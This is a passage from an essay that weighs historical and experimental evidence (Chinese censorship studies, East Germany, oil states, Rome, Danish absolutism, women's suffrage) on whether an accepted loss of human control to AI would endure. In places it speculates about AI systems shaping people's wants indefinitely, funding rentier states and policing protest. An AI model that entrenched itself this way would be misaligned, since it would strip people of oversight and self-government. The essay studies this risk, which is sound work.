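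Only 55% of the students who received the tool without further encouragement activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video streaming account activated theirs within a week. Students who used the tool spent almost no time on blocked news sites, and fewer than 5% visited them regularly.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters describing what the blocked sites offered, which made little difference. For the next two months they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. The quizzes got students reading, and they kept reading for more than a year after the payments stopped. Among active users, the encouragement added nearly seven minutes a week on the newspaper's site, compared with an average of about thirteen minutes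 a week for paying subscribers in the United States.

The encouraged students read more in weeks with more politically sensitive news, such as the week the Panama Papers, a leak about secret offshore companies, became public. At the end, 23% of them paid to keep the tool, but news was only one reason to pay, since the tool also gave access to Google, social media and entertainment sites.

Their opinions changed considerably. Compared with students who had not been reading foreign news, they reported 21% less trust in the central government, expected lower economic growth and were more likely to say that China's political system needed fundamental change. About 21% of the other students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among those who had received both the tool and the encouragement. But this group was no more likely to say they had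 joined a protest.

Supporters of the durability argument can point out that removing the barrier achieved almost nothing by itself, even though the students weren't loyal believers. Before the experiment, about 69% said they did not completely trust the central government, and a list experiment found no sign that they were hiding more distrust. They knew censorship existed but did not expect foreign news to tell them much. Similarly, Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that access to West German television had made East Germans more supportive of their own regime.

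The information also didn't spread far. When a student learned about a censored event, each roommate became only about 12 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang used these figures to simulate giving every student the tool. In the simulation, the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers rose by only 3 percentage points.

The same experiment gives critics of the durability argument some of their best evidence. The students had grown up with censorship, yet a few months of encouragement and at most ten dollars each in quiz money gave them a lasting interest in the information it hid. In the simulation, giving everyone the encouragement raised the share who knew about the Panama Papers to 98%. The students who had been most favourable to the government changed their views the most, although they would be expected to change the least if sincere support were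 the hardest kind to shift.

So the students' lack of interest persisted when nobody intervened, but it was easy to change. Publishing the facts about an unnoticed loss of control may therefore do little to help people notice it, whereas actively drawing their attention to those facts may do a lot. But someone has to be willing and able to do that. Chen and Yang had research funding and could direct students to a newspaper that the Chinese state did not control. After a worldwide handover to AI, there might be no newspaper outside AI control.

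Exposure changed the encouraged students' beliefs without always making them more accurate. They became slightly too pessimistic about Chinese share prices and too optimistic about American growth. The experiment also did not restore original opinions that censorship had covered up, and the encouragement was itself a mild form of preference shaping.

About 24% of the students dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates across the groups. The experiment was also small enough for the authorities to ignore. If someone had offered the same encouragement to every student in China, the government would probably have blocked it.

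### East Germans after reunification

In both Chinese studies, the state was still trying to shape opinion when researchers measured it. In East Germany, communist rule ended after about 45 years, so researchers could study what happened to people's wants afterwards.

*Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) draws on a large household survey that asked Germans in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for families and for people who were unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to say this was mainly the state's job, even after allowing for differences in income and employment. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

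The gap was also closing. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would disappear in one to two generations, or roughly 20 to 40 years. That is longer than a change of government takes, but shorter than the centuries that a permanent loss of control would have to last.

Their estimate assumed that opinion would keep converging at the same speed, but it has not. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to want the state to take responsibility for supporting people such as the unemployed or the sick, depending on the question. By 2017 the gaps had narrowed by only 4 to 12 points, and for most questions nearly all of that happened by 2002. At the pace from 2002 to 2017, opinions about support for the unemployed would meet in about 2025, those about support for the sick in about 2115, and those about support for people who need care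 in about 2225.

The longer projections can't be taken literally, because they extend a small and statistically uncertain change over a century or two. A straight line through the first five years was also misleading, because people seem to have adjusted quickly at first and then largely stopped. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the views of East and West Germans did not converge by a statistically detectable amount after 2002. Most of the later convergence came from younger people replacing older ones. West Germans had also moved towards the East German view, so some of the convergence did not require East Germans to change their views.

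Even people who never lived under communism show traces of its influence. Among Germans born between 1990 and 1999, those with at least one parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families and old people. On the other three questions, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Being born in the East made no detectable difference, which suggests that these views came more from parents than from neighbours or schools. This evidence is tentative because the sample had fewer than 900 people.

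Some of the gap may be older than communism. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) found that the two halves already differed before the Second World War. In the December 1924 election, left-wing parties won about 41% of the vote in counties that later became East German and 25% in those that became West German. About a fifth of East Germany's population then left before 1961, and those who stayed were probably more sympathetic to communism.

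Becker and colleagues therefore think that earlier research may have attributed differences to communist rule that it did not cause, but they don't conclude that it had no effect. Old voting patterns cannot easily explain why opinions changed so quickly between 1997 and 2002, when people were getting used to the same institutions.

It is also unclear how communist rule would have changed people's wants. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, mentions teaching in schools as one possible cause. But people may simply have grown used to a state that provided for them. If so, a government or an AI system could change what people want by looking after them, without any propaganda.

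East Germans continued to believe that the state should provide for people, but this belief did not save the state that had encouraged it. Those who held it in 1997 had mostly been adults in 1989, when crowds brought down the government. A population can therefore reject an arrangement and still keep some of the wants it acquired under it. If people handed control to AI, how much they liked its services would matter less than whether they also came to dislike making decisions themselves, or lost interest in doing so. None of the German survey questions measured how people felt about making their own decisions.

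### When each generation resets what is normal

A loss of control can last even if people don't want it, because they may never realise how much an earlier generation controlled. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem among his colleagues, which he called "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured decline from there. Stocks were smaller when the next generation started, so its baseline was lower. Pauly recalled that a colleague's grandfather, who fished off Denmark in the 1920s, was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets. Tuna had since become so scarce there that the complaint sounded strange.

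The same process could hide a loss of control. Suppose the residents of an apartment building make 100 decisions a year, and each generation hands a fifth of the decisions it inherited to a management company. The residents are left with 80 decisions after the first generation, 64 after the second and about 51 after the third. They have lost almost half their control, but no generation has seen more than a fifth of it go.

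In his essay, Pauly supported his argument with anecdotes but did not test it. Ten years later, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common near the shore.

Older people may also remember the past as better than it was. Sarah Papworth and colleagues therefore argued in 2009 that a proper test has to compare people's beliefs with independent records of what changed. They also distinguished between young people never knowing the earlier conditions and older people forgetting them, and found signs of both when they asked residents of a Yorkshire village about local birds.

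Outside ecology, the evidence is thinner and less direct. In 2019, Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States and found that people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them. They seemed to judge what was normal by roughly the previous two to eight years. However, the language of their posts suggested that extreme temperatures still made them just as unhappy. If the same is true in politics, people can stop talking about a loss without coming to like it, and might still welcome its reversal.

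People's standards can shift within minutes in a laboratory. In experiments published in 2018, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked people to pick out the blue dots from a series of blue and purple ones. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. They widened their idea of a threatening face or an unethical research proposal in the same way. Residents who once ran their building might likewise come to count choosing the lobby's colour as running it. But people who had suffered few abuses of power might start objecting to small ones, which would make them harder to rule.

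These studies show that people's standards adapt, but not that whole societies forget political powers they once had. Politics may well differ from fishing, partly because few people counted fish a century ago, whereas constitutions, election results and newspapers record who used to decide what. Parents also pass on their expectations. Young Germans born after reunification would be expected to take the new system as their baseline, yet they kept some of their parents' expectations. A family could preserve a memory of self-government in the same way, although it could just as easily preserve approval of the handover that ended it.

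Shifting baselines could plausibly keep a loss unnoticed. Studies of fishers support this well, but researchers have done little direct testing in politics. Even where baselines do shift, the main effect is that people are less likely to notice a loss without help. The Beijing students had also been unaware of much that censorship hid from them, and they learned about it readily once someone gave them a reason to look.

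### Shaping that needs upkeep and shaping that renews itself

To maintain its censorship, the Chinese state has to keep blocking sites and deleting posts. Chen and Yang doubt that it could safely stop, because foreign news outlets could then advertise to Chinese readers and create the demand for their news that is now missing. East Germans' expectations of the state weakened after 1990 but lasted for decades without any such effort, and some people passed them on to their children.

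How long a want lasts once nobody promotes it depends on how many people in each generation pick it up from the one before. Suppose every 100 people with the want are succeeded by 70 who share it, counting their own children and anyone else they pass it on to. The number of people with the want then halves in about two generations. If they are succeeded by 90, halving takes six or seven generations, or about 200 years. If they are succeeded by 100 or more, the want can survive indefinitely.

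These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for acceptance of a loss of control. But a study that follows people for 18 months, or even 27 years, cannot establish whether a change is permanent, because a view that loses 10% of its followers each generation would look almost the same for most of a lifetime as one that loses none.

Reshaped wants that need continued reinforcement are fragile only if that reinforcement can stop. Governments run out of money, lose wars and change leaders, and their propaganda usually stops when they fall. If AI systems could teach, inform and entertain people for almost nothing, they might keep reinforcing a want for as long as they ran, and even one that would otherwise fade within a few years could last for centuries. How long it lasted would then depend on whether anyone could still interrupt the systems and had a reason to.

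## Do comfort and prosperity keep people quiet?

A government that gives people enough of what they want may not need to change what they want. People who live well under an arrangement risk losing that comfort if they challenge it, so comfort could keep opposition from forming (step 3 of the durability argument). The oil-rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the closest thing to a test, because they have supported their citizens for decades while giving most of them little say in government.

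### States that pay their citizens

Economists call income "rent" when it comes from owning something, such as an oil field, rather than from work. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) describes states where such income dominates. The money comes from abroad, few people help to produce it, and the government receives most of it. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue, but no more than 2 to 3% of workers produced and distributed the oil wealth.

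The governments passed much of this money on. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, began buying land from leading families at prices that had little to do with market value. Gulf governments also hired most citizens who wanted a public job. Foreign companies had to sell through local agents, so a citizen could earn money by lending his name. Beblawi describes layers of beneficiaries with the state at the top, much like the pyramid of favourites that La Boétie thought kept tyrants in power.

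Beblawi argued that people who pay virtually no taxes are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". The American colonists had refused to be taxed without representation, while Gulf rulers neither taxed their subjects nor gave them representation.

Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a model for governments that are funded by AI profits and need little from their citizens. They argue that the need for an educated workforce helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, and a state that relied on AI would lose that need too.

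The comparison is inexact because Beblawi insisted that the rent must come from abroad. He thought rent from inside a country depends on a productive domestic economy, and therefore on a class of producers. AI profits might well be domestic, but machines would do most of the work, so that class could be tiny.

### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared the democracy scores of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership, and each country's democracy score five years earlier. He estimated that depending on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people, had no such effect.

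Ross also tried to find out why oil has this effect. If low taxes explain part of it, then adding taxes to the model should shrink oil's estimated effect. Adding taxes shrank it by 17%, adding government spending by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%, so none of these explained most of the effect. The link with taxes also faded within two or three years, which suggests that people object to a new tax quickly or not at all.

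The study's main weakness is that oil states differ from other states in many ways. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically detectable effect when he used a method that in effect compares each country only with its own past.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) on that comparison, using records going back to 1800. They plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. More resource wealth went with less democracy in only eight of them and with more democracy in 19. They saw no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no sign in their statistical tests that oil held democracy back.

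Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the 53 histories lacked a control group. Most oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries did so faster. Andersen and Ross reran the statistical tests on the same data, still comparing countries with their own past, but allowed oil's effect to change around 1980. They found no strong evidence that oil harmed democracy before then, but a clear anti-democratic effect afterwards.

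The difference is visible in the share of countries that became democratic in an average year:

| Period | Oil income that counts as a producer | Other countries | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | Over $100 a person | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | Over $100 a person | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1940–1980 | Over $500 a person | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | Over $500 a person | 3.51% | 0.74% |

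These percentages are roughly reversal rates, although many of the countries were gaining democracy for the first time. At the rates in the last row, half of the dictatorships without major oil income would become democracies within about 20 years, and half of those with it within about 94 years. The first two rows show that after 1980 the rate fell only slightly for oil producers as a whole and more than doubled elsewhere, so oil seems to have protected rulers from a wave of democratisation.

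Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments took over their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. According to one estimate they cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They say they cannot prove this explanation. If the same applied to AI, governments would still depend on other taxpayers as long as AI companies kept most of their profits, and the danger would come from the companies' own power. Taxing or nationalising the companies would spread the wealth but could also create a rentier state.

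Andersen and Ross calculate that even after 1980, oil explains only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores among the dictatorships it affects. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that Latin American dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Still, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the research, Ross (2013) concludes that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

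The evidence is much weaker for countries that are already democratic, where oil has no average effect in the studies Andersen and Ross cite. Higher income also seems to weaken oil's effect. Ross's 2001 model predicts that a large oil discovery would lower a country's democracy score by almost a full point if its income were $800 a person, but by only about a sixth of a point if it were $8,000. Norway has exported oil for half a century and remains a democracy. However, most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change, so Norway's example offers only limited reassurance.

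### The Gulf monarchies in 2011

In early 2011, protesters forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and the Gulf's rulers increased public spending. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $37 billion in benefits in February and $93 billion more in March. The money paid for housing, bonuses for public employees, support for the unemployed, and 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, which ran the police.

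Activists had called for a "day of rage" on 11 March. The government banned demonstrations, senior clerics declared them un-Islamic, and police filled the streets of Riyadh. Almost nobody came. A teacher who did, Khaled al-Johani, told foreign reporters that he wanted freedom, and he spent more than a year in prison. The king announced the larger package a week later, so the package cannot explain why people stayed at home. Members of the Shia minority in the Eastern Province, who had long complained of discrimination, protested before and after the announcement.

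All six Gulf monarchies offered their citizens money or jobs that year, with different results:

| Monarchy | Benefits | Protest | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | About $130 billion in spending | Almost none in Riyadh, repeated in the Eastern Province | Ban on protest, arrests, shootings in the east |
| Kuwait | About $3,500 for each citizen and free basic food | Large, and a crowd entered parliament | Riot police and arrests |
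| Oman | 50,000 promised jobs and unemployment benefit | Strikes and sit-ins in several cities | Police killed at least one protester |
| Bahrain | About $2,650 for each family | Mass protests for over a month | Dozens of deaths, foreign troops |
| Qatar | Large pay rises for public employees | Almost none | Little |
| United Arab Emirates | Higher military pensions and spending on poorer areas | A petition for an elected parliament | Five activists jailed |

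Comfort explains some of the difference in unrest between the Gulf states. Qatar had the most oil and gas wealth per citizen and was the quietest, while Bahrain and Oman had the least and saw some of the most serious unrest. But Kuwait was also very rich, and its prime minister still had to resign after protests. Kuwaitis had an elected parliament and more freedom to criticise the government, so they may have protested because it was safer, not because they were less content.

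In Bahrain, King Hamad promised the $2,650 payments three days before protests were due to begin, but the protests went ahead. Most of the country's citizens are Shia and the royal family is Sunni. Many protesters wanted an elected government and an end to discrimination, and the payments addressed neither demand. On 10 March, Bahrain's neighbours promised it $10 billion in aid over ten years. Four days later, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police arrived to support the government, and Bahraini forces then cleared the protesters' camp. An inquiry set up by the king linked 35 deaths to the unrest by mid-April and found that security forces had tortured detainees.

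Comfort and coercion are hard to separate in these cases. The 60,000 new Saudi security jobs gave families an income and also enlarged the state's security forces. A government that pays someone's salary can also threaten to take it away. After the crackdown in Bahrain, ministries and companies dismissed thousands of workers accused of joining strikes or protests. Someone who kept quiet to protect a government salary might have thought the bargain was fair or might have been afraid, and would have behaved the same either way.

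Cutting the payments while leaving the police in place would help show which of the two keeps people quiet. Falling oil prices provided a mild version of that experiment. Daoud, in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, recounts that in 2015 Saudi Arabia was on course to run out of money within two years. The government cut subsidies, introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, and no uprising followed. The Baker Institute's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* points out that such measures contradict four decades of scholarship on what rentier rulers can do.

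Perhaps the bargain was more flexible than scholars had thought, or perhaps force did more to keep people quiet. The cuts were also modest. Daoud notes that taxes in the Gulf raise less than 5% of national income, compared with about 25% in advanced economies, and that leaders presented these taxes as a way to take money back from foreign residents. A larger loss had more effect in Jordan. Falling foreign aid and remittances there in the 1980s increased the pressure for political representation, according to a study by Laurie Brand that Ross cites.

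### When improvement makes people demand more

Tocqueville came to a very different view of comfort in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856). He observed that France had grown richer in the decades before 1789, and that discontent was greatest in the regions that had improved most. He argued that people had put up with hardships they thought inevitable, but found them unbearable once they could imagine escaping them. If he was right, prosperity can lead people to demand change where they had been resigned to their conditions.

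In 1962 the American sociologist James C. Davies combined this idea with Karl Marx's prediction that workers would revolt as their misery grew. Davies argued that revolutions are most likely when living standards improve for a long time and then fall sharply while expectations keep rising. On a graph, living standards look like a letter J lying face down. His main examples were an 1842 rebellion in Rhode Island, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952.

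Suppose a family's income grows by 4% a year for ten years, from 100 to 148. The family expects 154 the next year, but its income falls by a tenth, to 133. That is still a third more than it started with, but about 13% less than it expected. Davies thought this gap between expected and actual income matters more to people than how much they have.

Davies later used the theory to explain the 1960s riots in Black neighbourhoods of American cities. Miller, Bolce and Halligan (1977) tested that explanation in *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots*. Davies had divided average family income by average years of schooling and compared the result for non-white Americans with that for the whole population. His figures rose and then fell, but the timing of the fall implied that unrest should have peaked in the mid-1950s, about a decade before the riots. Davies suggested that later violence against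 Black people in the South had finally set off the anger.

Miller and colleagues rebuilt the measure from surveys of individuals between 1956 and 1968, and the J-curve disappeared. The ratio of Black to white scores fluctuated between 0.83 and 1.09 without a pattern. Black respondents scored slightly higher in four of the seven years, but only because people with little schooling earn more per year of schooling. The measure therefore could not show whether anyone was frustrated.

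The failure of this measure does not refute the J-curve in general. But Davies started from revolutions and looked for a reversal before each one, which has the same flaw that Andersen and Ross found in Haber and Menaldo's 53 histories. Many countries have a recession after a long boom, but few of them have a revolution. To test the theory, researchers would also have to count the reversals that were not followed by a revolution. Until they do, it is reasonable to believe that comfortable people resent losing what they have, but not that a downturn will make them rebel.

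### Rule by managed popularity

A ruler can also survive a downturn by persuading people that it isn't his fault. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern dictators depend on this. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2018) describes a shift in recent decades from mass repression to a softer dictatorship, in which rulers seek real popularity by convincing the public that they are competent.

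*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a leader whose competence citizens cannot observe directly. They judge him by their own living standards, state propaganda and what a better-informed elite says in independent media, and they overthrow him if they decide he is incompetent. He can spend money on propaganda, censoring the media, buying the elite's silence or police, but that leaves less money for the living standards by which citizens judge him.

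*How Modern Dictators Survive*, which presents an earlier version of Guriev and Treisman's model, shows that an incompetent dictator can stay in power as long as economic shocks are not too large. His reputation may even improve while people get poorer. In hard times, a dictator who relies on censorship devotes more of his spending to censorship and propaganda. This may explain why poor performance does not always lead to revolt, and why such a ruler's popularity does not depend on comfort alone.

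The people in this model accept being ruled because they have been misled about the ruler. They know he is in charge, so they have noticed the loss of control, but their approval would not count as informed. They could withdraw it if the economy did badly enough to outweigh the propaganda, or if someone in the elite spoke out and the public heard.

### If the payments never ran out

Evidence from oil states suggests that comfort keeps people quiet while government payments last, and perhaps through moderate cuts as well. It does little to quiet people whose main complaint is about something else, as in Bahrain. How long the quiet lasts therefore depends largely on how often the money runs out.

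Oil revenue falls short fairly often. Daoud lists volatility among the main problems with living on rents, and estimates that Gulf governments as a group have become more dependent on a high oil price since 2016. They have tried to reduce the risk by building up investment funds that earn returns even when oil is cheap. An AI economy that produced most goods without human workers could reduce it much further. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even brutal systems in the past eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, because they still relied on people, and that AI could remove this limit.

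Abundance would also make bad rulers harder to recognise. As an invented example in the spirit of Guriev and Treisman's model, suppose a competent ruler delivers a good year 80% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time. The incompetent ruler then has about one chance in a thousand of ten good years in a row, so people will probably notice his incompetence. If AI raises these figures to 99% and 98%, his chance of ten good years in a row is about 82%, and citizens who judge him by their living standards would learn almost nothing about his competence.

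But AI would not remove every source of disappointment. If people got used to rapid growth, even a slowdown could open the kind of gap Davies described. Things like land and social status would also stay scarce, and payments could not give everyone more of them. Most countries do not have leading AI companies to tax, so their governments might depend on transfers from countries that do, as Jordan depends on aid.

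The larger uncertainty is whether a government that could always afford to pay people would keep paying them. Gulf rulers spent heavily in 2011 because they feared that unrest could bring them down. A government whose automated police could stop any protest would have much less to fear, and less reason to keep paying people whose work it did not need. It might continue out of habit or kindness, or because the law required it. If it stopped, people would lose the comfort that had kept them quiet, but by then their anger might not threaten the government or give them much chance of regaining control.

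## How long accepted subordination has lasted, and what ended it

The claim that accepted losses of control last longer than coerced ones is partly about centuries, and only history covers periods that long. Gulf rulers have been paying their citizens for about seventy years, which is already longer than any survey or experiment on acceptance has run. In Rome under the emperors, Denmark under its absolute kings, countries where women could not vote, and the Pacific islands of Tokelau, many people went along with having little control. Rule over Sparta's helots and the Soviet Union's satellite states depended openly on force.

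### Rome under the emperors

Citizens of the Roman Republic elected their officials every year and voted on laws, although a few hundred senators dominated politics and citizens had to be in Rome to vote. Nearly two decades of civil war ended in 31 BC, when the future emperor Augustus defeated his last serious rivals at Actium. Four years later he announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people, but he kept command of most of the army. Historians call the resulting system the Principate. Augustus made the important decisions, although consuls still took office each year and senators still debated.

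Many Romans wanted Augustus to have even more power. In 22 BC, during a food shortage, a crowd shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they made him dictator. He refused the title but took charge of the grain supply.

But Augustus had also helped to kill many of the people most likely to object. In 43 BC he and two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. The ancient historian Appian put the number at about 300 senators and 2,000 men of the next rank. The Romans who later seemed content were partly those who had survived the wars and the lists.

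A Roman who was 18 when the civil wars began would have been 80 when Augustus died in AD 14. About a century later, the historian Tacitus wrote in *The Annals* that magistrates had kept the same titles, and exclaimed, "How few were left who had seen the republic!" He says that when Augustus grew frail, a few people spoke pointlessly about the benefits of liberty. In AD 14, Augustus's successor, Tiberius, moved the election of senior magistrates from the people to the Senate, and the people did little more than grumble.

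This is the best historical support for step 4 of the durability argument, in which children grow up thinking an arrangement is normal. But fear contributed to the calm as well as forgetting. Romans associated the end of the Republic with civil war, and many worried that removing the emperor would bring it back.

Senators tried to reverse the arrangement at least once. After conspirators murdered the emperor Caligula in AD 41, the Senate discussed restoring the Republic. Meanwhile, the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's household troops, had found Caligula's uncle Claudius in the palace and proclaimed him emperor. The Senate gave way within about two days. The historian Josephus reports that ordinary Romans also preferred an emperor, because they expected him to restrain the senators.

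Emperors ruled in the West for about 500 years, until a military commander deposed the last of them in 476, and nobody restored the Republic in that time. Individual emperors were much less secure than the office itself. Four men held it in the year 69 alone, and rivals or conspirators killed many others. Romans could remove a bad ruler by violence and still have no say in choosing the next one. Similarly, a town might replace the company that supplies its AI without ever governing itself again.

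### Denmark's absolute kings

For about two centuries before 1660, a new king of Denmark normally had to sign a charter limiting his power before the noblemen on the Council of the Realm would recognise him. A war with Sweden then left the state owing large sums, and in September 1660 Frederick III gathered the nobles, clergy and burghers (townspeople with civic rights) in Copenhagen to deal with the debt. The clergy and burghers resented the nobles' privileges and proposed making the crown hereditary, which would end the nobles' power to bargain with each new king.

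The nobles resisted. On 10 October the king declared a state of emergency and soldiers closed the city gates, and within days the nobles gave in. The estates then released the king from his charter, and a few months later their members signed an act giving him and his heirs absolute power. The King's Law of 1665 turned this into a constitution for both Denmark and Norway, which he also ruled.

Historians disagree about how freely the estates consented. Those who call it a coup point to the soldiers and the closed gates. But two of the three estates had asked for a hereditary crown, probably without expecting absolute rule to follow. The loss they accepted fell mainly on the nobles. Peasants, who made up most of the population, had no seats at the meeting.

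Denmark's absolute monarchy lasted 188 years. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip argued in 1958 that its later kings paid close attention to educated opinion, which would help explain why they faced so little opposition. In the 1830s the monarchy created assemblies that could advise the king but not make laws. These gave liberals a place to meet and a legitimate reason to discuss politics.

Absolute rule in Denmark ended within days. Frederick VII became king in January 1848, and in February a revolution in Paris set off others across Europe. On 21 March about 15,000 people marched through Copenhagen to demand new ministers and a free constitution. When they reached the palace, they learned that the king had already dismissed his ministers. He signed a constitution in June 1849. Danes had seldom challenged absolute rule directly, but when a large crowd did, it succeeded almost at once.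 This resembles the invented case in the first section in which a loss that people endorse is easy to reverse.

In Norway the same arrangement ended 34 years earlier and for a different reason. Denmark had sided with Napoleon, and after his defeats it had to give Norway to Sweden in January 1814. Norwegians refused the transfer, and 112 representatives wrote a constitution in about five weeks. Sweden invaded that summer and the Norwegians had to accept its king, but they kept the constitution with some changes. An unplanned shock had returned some control to them, though under a new monarch.

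### Women who did not want the vote

Most women who could not vote in the nineteenth century had never had the right, so they had lacked control more than lost it. One exception was New Jersey, which let women with enough property vote from 1776 until 1807, when legislators took the right away. Women there did not get it back for 113 years.

Women also organised against their own right to vote. According to the National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts*, thirteen upper-class Boston women formed a committee in 1882 to oppose women voting in local elections. They argued that men already represented their families, and that women could achieve more through charity and personal influence. One of them, Clara Leonard, believed women had more power without the vote.

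These women fit the definition of a preferred loss unusually well, because they knew what they were refusing and explained why. But they were not typical. Many had husbands who were legislators, lawyers or businessmen, so they could influence politics in ways a factory worker could not. Some also disliked the idea of poor, immigrant or non-white women voting.

In 1895 the Massachusetts legislature held a non-binding referendum on whether women should vote in local elections. Women could take part if they had registered to vote for school committees, which they had been allowed to do since 1879. About 600,000 women were eligible. According to Primary Research's *Woman Suffrage in Massachusetts*, only about 24,000 women voted, 96% of them in favor. Men rejected the proposal by about two to one.

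Both sides claimed the result supported them. Opponents of suffrage had asked women to stay at home and declared that silence would mean "opposition or indifference", according to the National Park Service. They then cited the low turnout as proof that most women did not want to vote, while suffragists pointed to the 96%.

Neither figure shows what the women who did not vote thought. Some were following the opponents' request to stay at home, but Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016) notes that some suffragists also called for a boycott, because the result would not be binding. Voting also took some courage. A local newspaper praised "five brave ladies" from South Acton for facing the registrars and answering their questions. In all of Acton, 21 women registered and 20 voted.

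The suffragist *Woman's Journal* conceded that most women were indifferent to the vote. In an item preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers, it argued that among women who did care, those who wanted the vote had always outnumbered their opponents by at least five to one. Low turnout in school elections was also weak evidence of indifference, because people may ignore a small share of power and still want a larger one. The suffragist Harriet Robinson complained in 1881 that women could choose committee members but had no say over school budgets or even their children's textbooks.

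The Harvard scholar Bernbaum (1916), in *Anti-Suffrage Essays*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same silence. He claimed that nine in ten Massachusetts women did not want to vote, and he counted indifference as opposition. He reasoned that a woman who thought men oppressed her would say so. He did raise one point that was awkward for the suffragists. They had worked against a 1913 bill that would have let women vote on the question, which he took to mean that they expected to lose.

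By 1915 more than 35,000 women belonged to the main anti-suffrage association. That year Massachusetts men voted on women's suffrage again. After twenty years of campaigning, the share in favour was only about three percentage points higher than among men in 1895.

Women in Massachusetts got the vote in 1920 through an amendment to the national constitution. Mass Moments' *November 2, 1915* identifies the First World War as the turning point. Suffragists offered to support the American war effort, and President Woodrow Wilson came to back their cause as a war measure. The Massachusetts legislature ratified the amendment in 1919, four years after the state's male voters had rejected women's suffrage.

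The women's opposition to suffrage disappeared quickly. Their association dissolved, and many former members registered to vote. One told a newspaper on election day that she had not believed in suffrage, "but it's come". People can sincerely prefer not to have control and still use it once they have it, and few then try to give it back.

In Switzerland, men had to approve women's suffrage in a national referendum. The Swiss Parliament's *Women's suffrage* traces the first demands to Zurich in 1868. Two motions reached parliament's lower house in 1918, but the government did not act on them. It also ignored a 1929 petition with 249,237 signatures, including 170,397 from women. Switzerland then had about four million people, so perhaps one adult woman in eight had signed.

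Switzerland's first national vote on women's suffrage came only in 1959, after the government had angered women's organisations by trying to give new civil protection duties to women, who still could not vote. Two-thirds of male voters rejected women's suffrage. In 1968 the government considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights without accepting its provisions on women's political rights. Women's associations protested, and the government called another referendum. In February 1971, 65.7% of the men who voted approved women's suffrage, according to the Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021).

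| Vote on women's suffrage | Who voted | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1895 | Women, about 4% of those eligible | 96% |
| Massachusetts, 1895 | Men | 32% |
| Massachusetts, 1915 | Men | 35% |
| Switzerland, 1959 | Men | 33% |
| Switzerland, 1971 | Men | 66% |

Swiss men came to accept women's suffrage in twelve years, after refusing it for a century. The Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland* credits women's persistence, a more liberal society and pressure from abroad, where almost every other European country had let women vote. Three cantons had also introduced women's suffrage for their own elections after the 1959 vote, which let Swiss men see the effects in their own country. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, however, women could not vote in cantonal elections until 1991, after Switzerland's highest court had forced the change, as Le News'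 *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021) reports.

In both places, a constituency for reversal formed even though most women did not visibly campaign. This contradicts at least the strong form of step 3 of the durability argument, which holds that acceptance leaves nobody wanting change. But these constituencies took decades to succeed, partly because acceptance let legislators tell campaigners that most women had not asked for the vote.

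### Tokelau's two referendums

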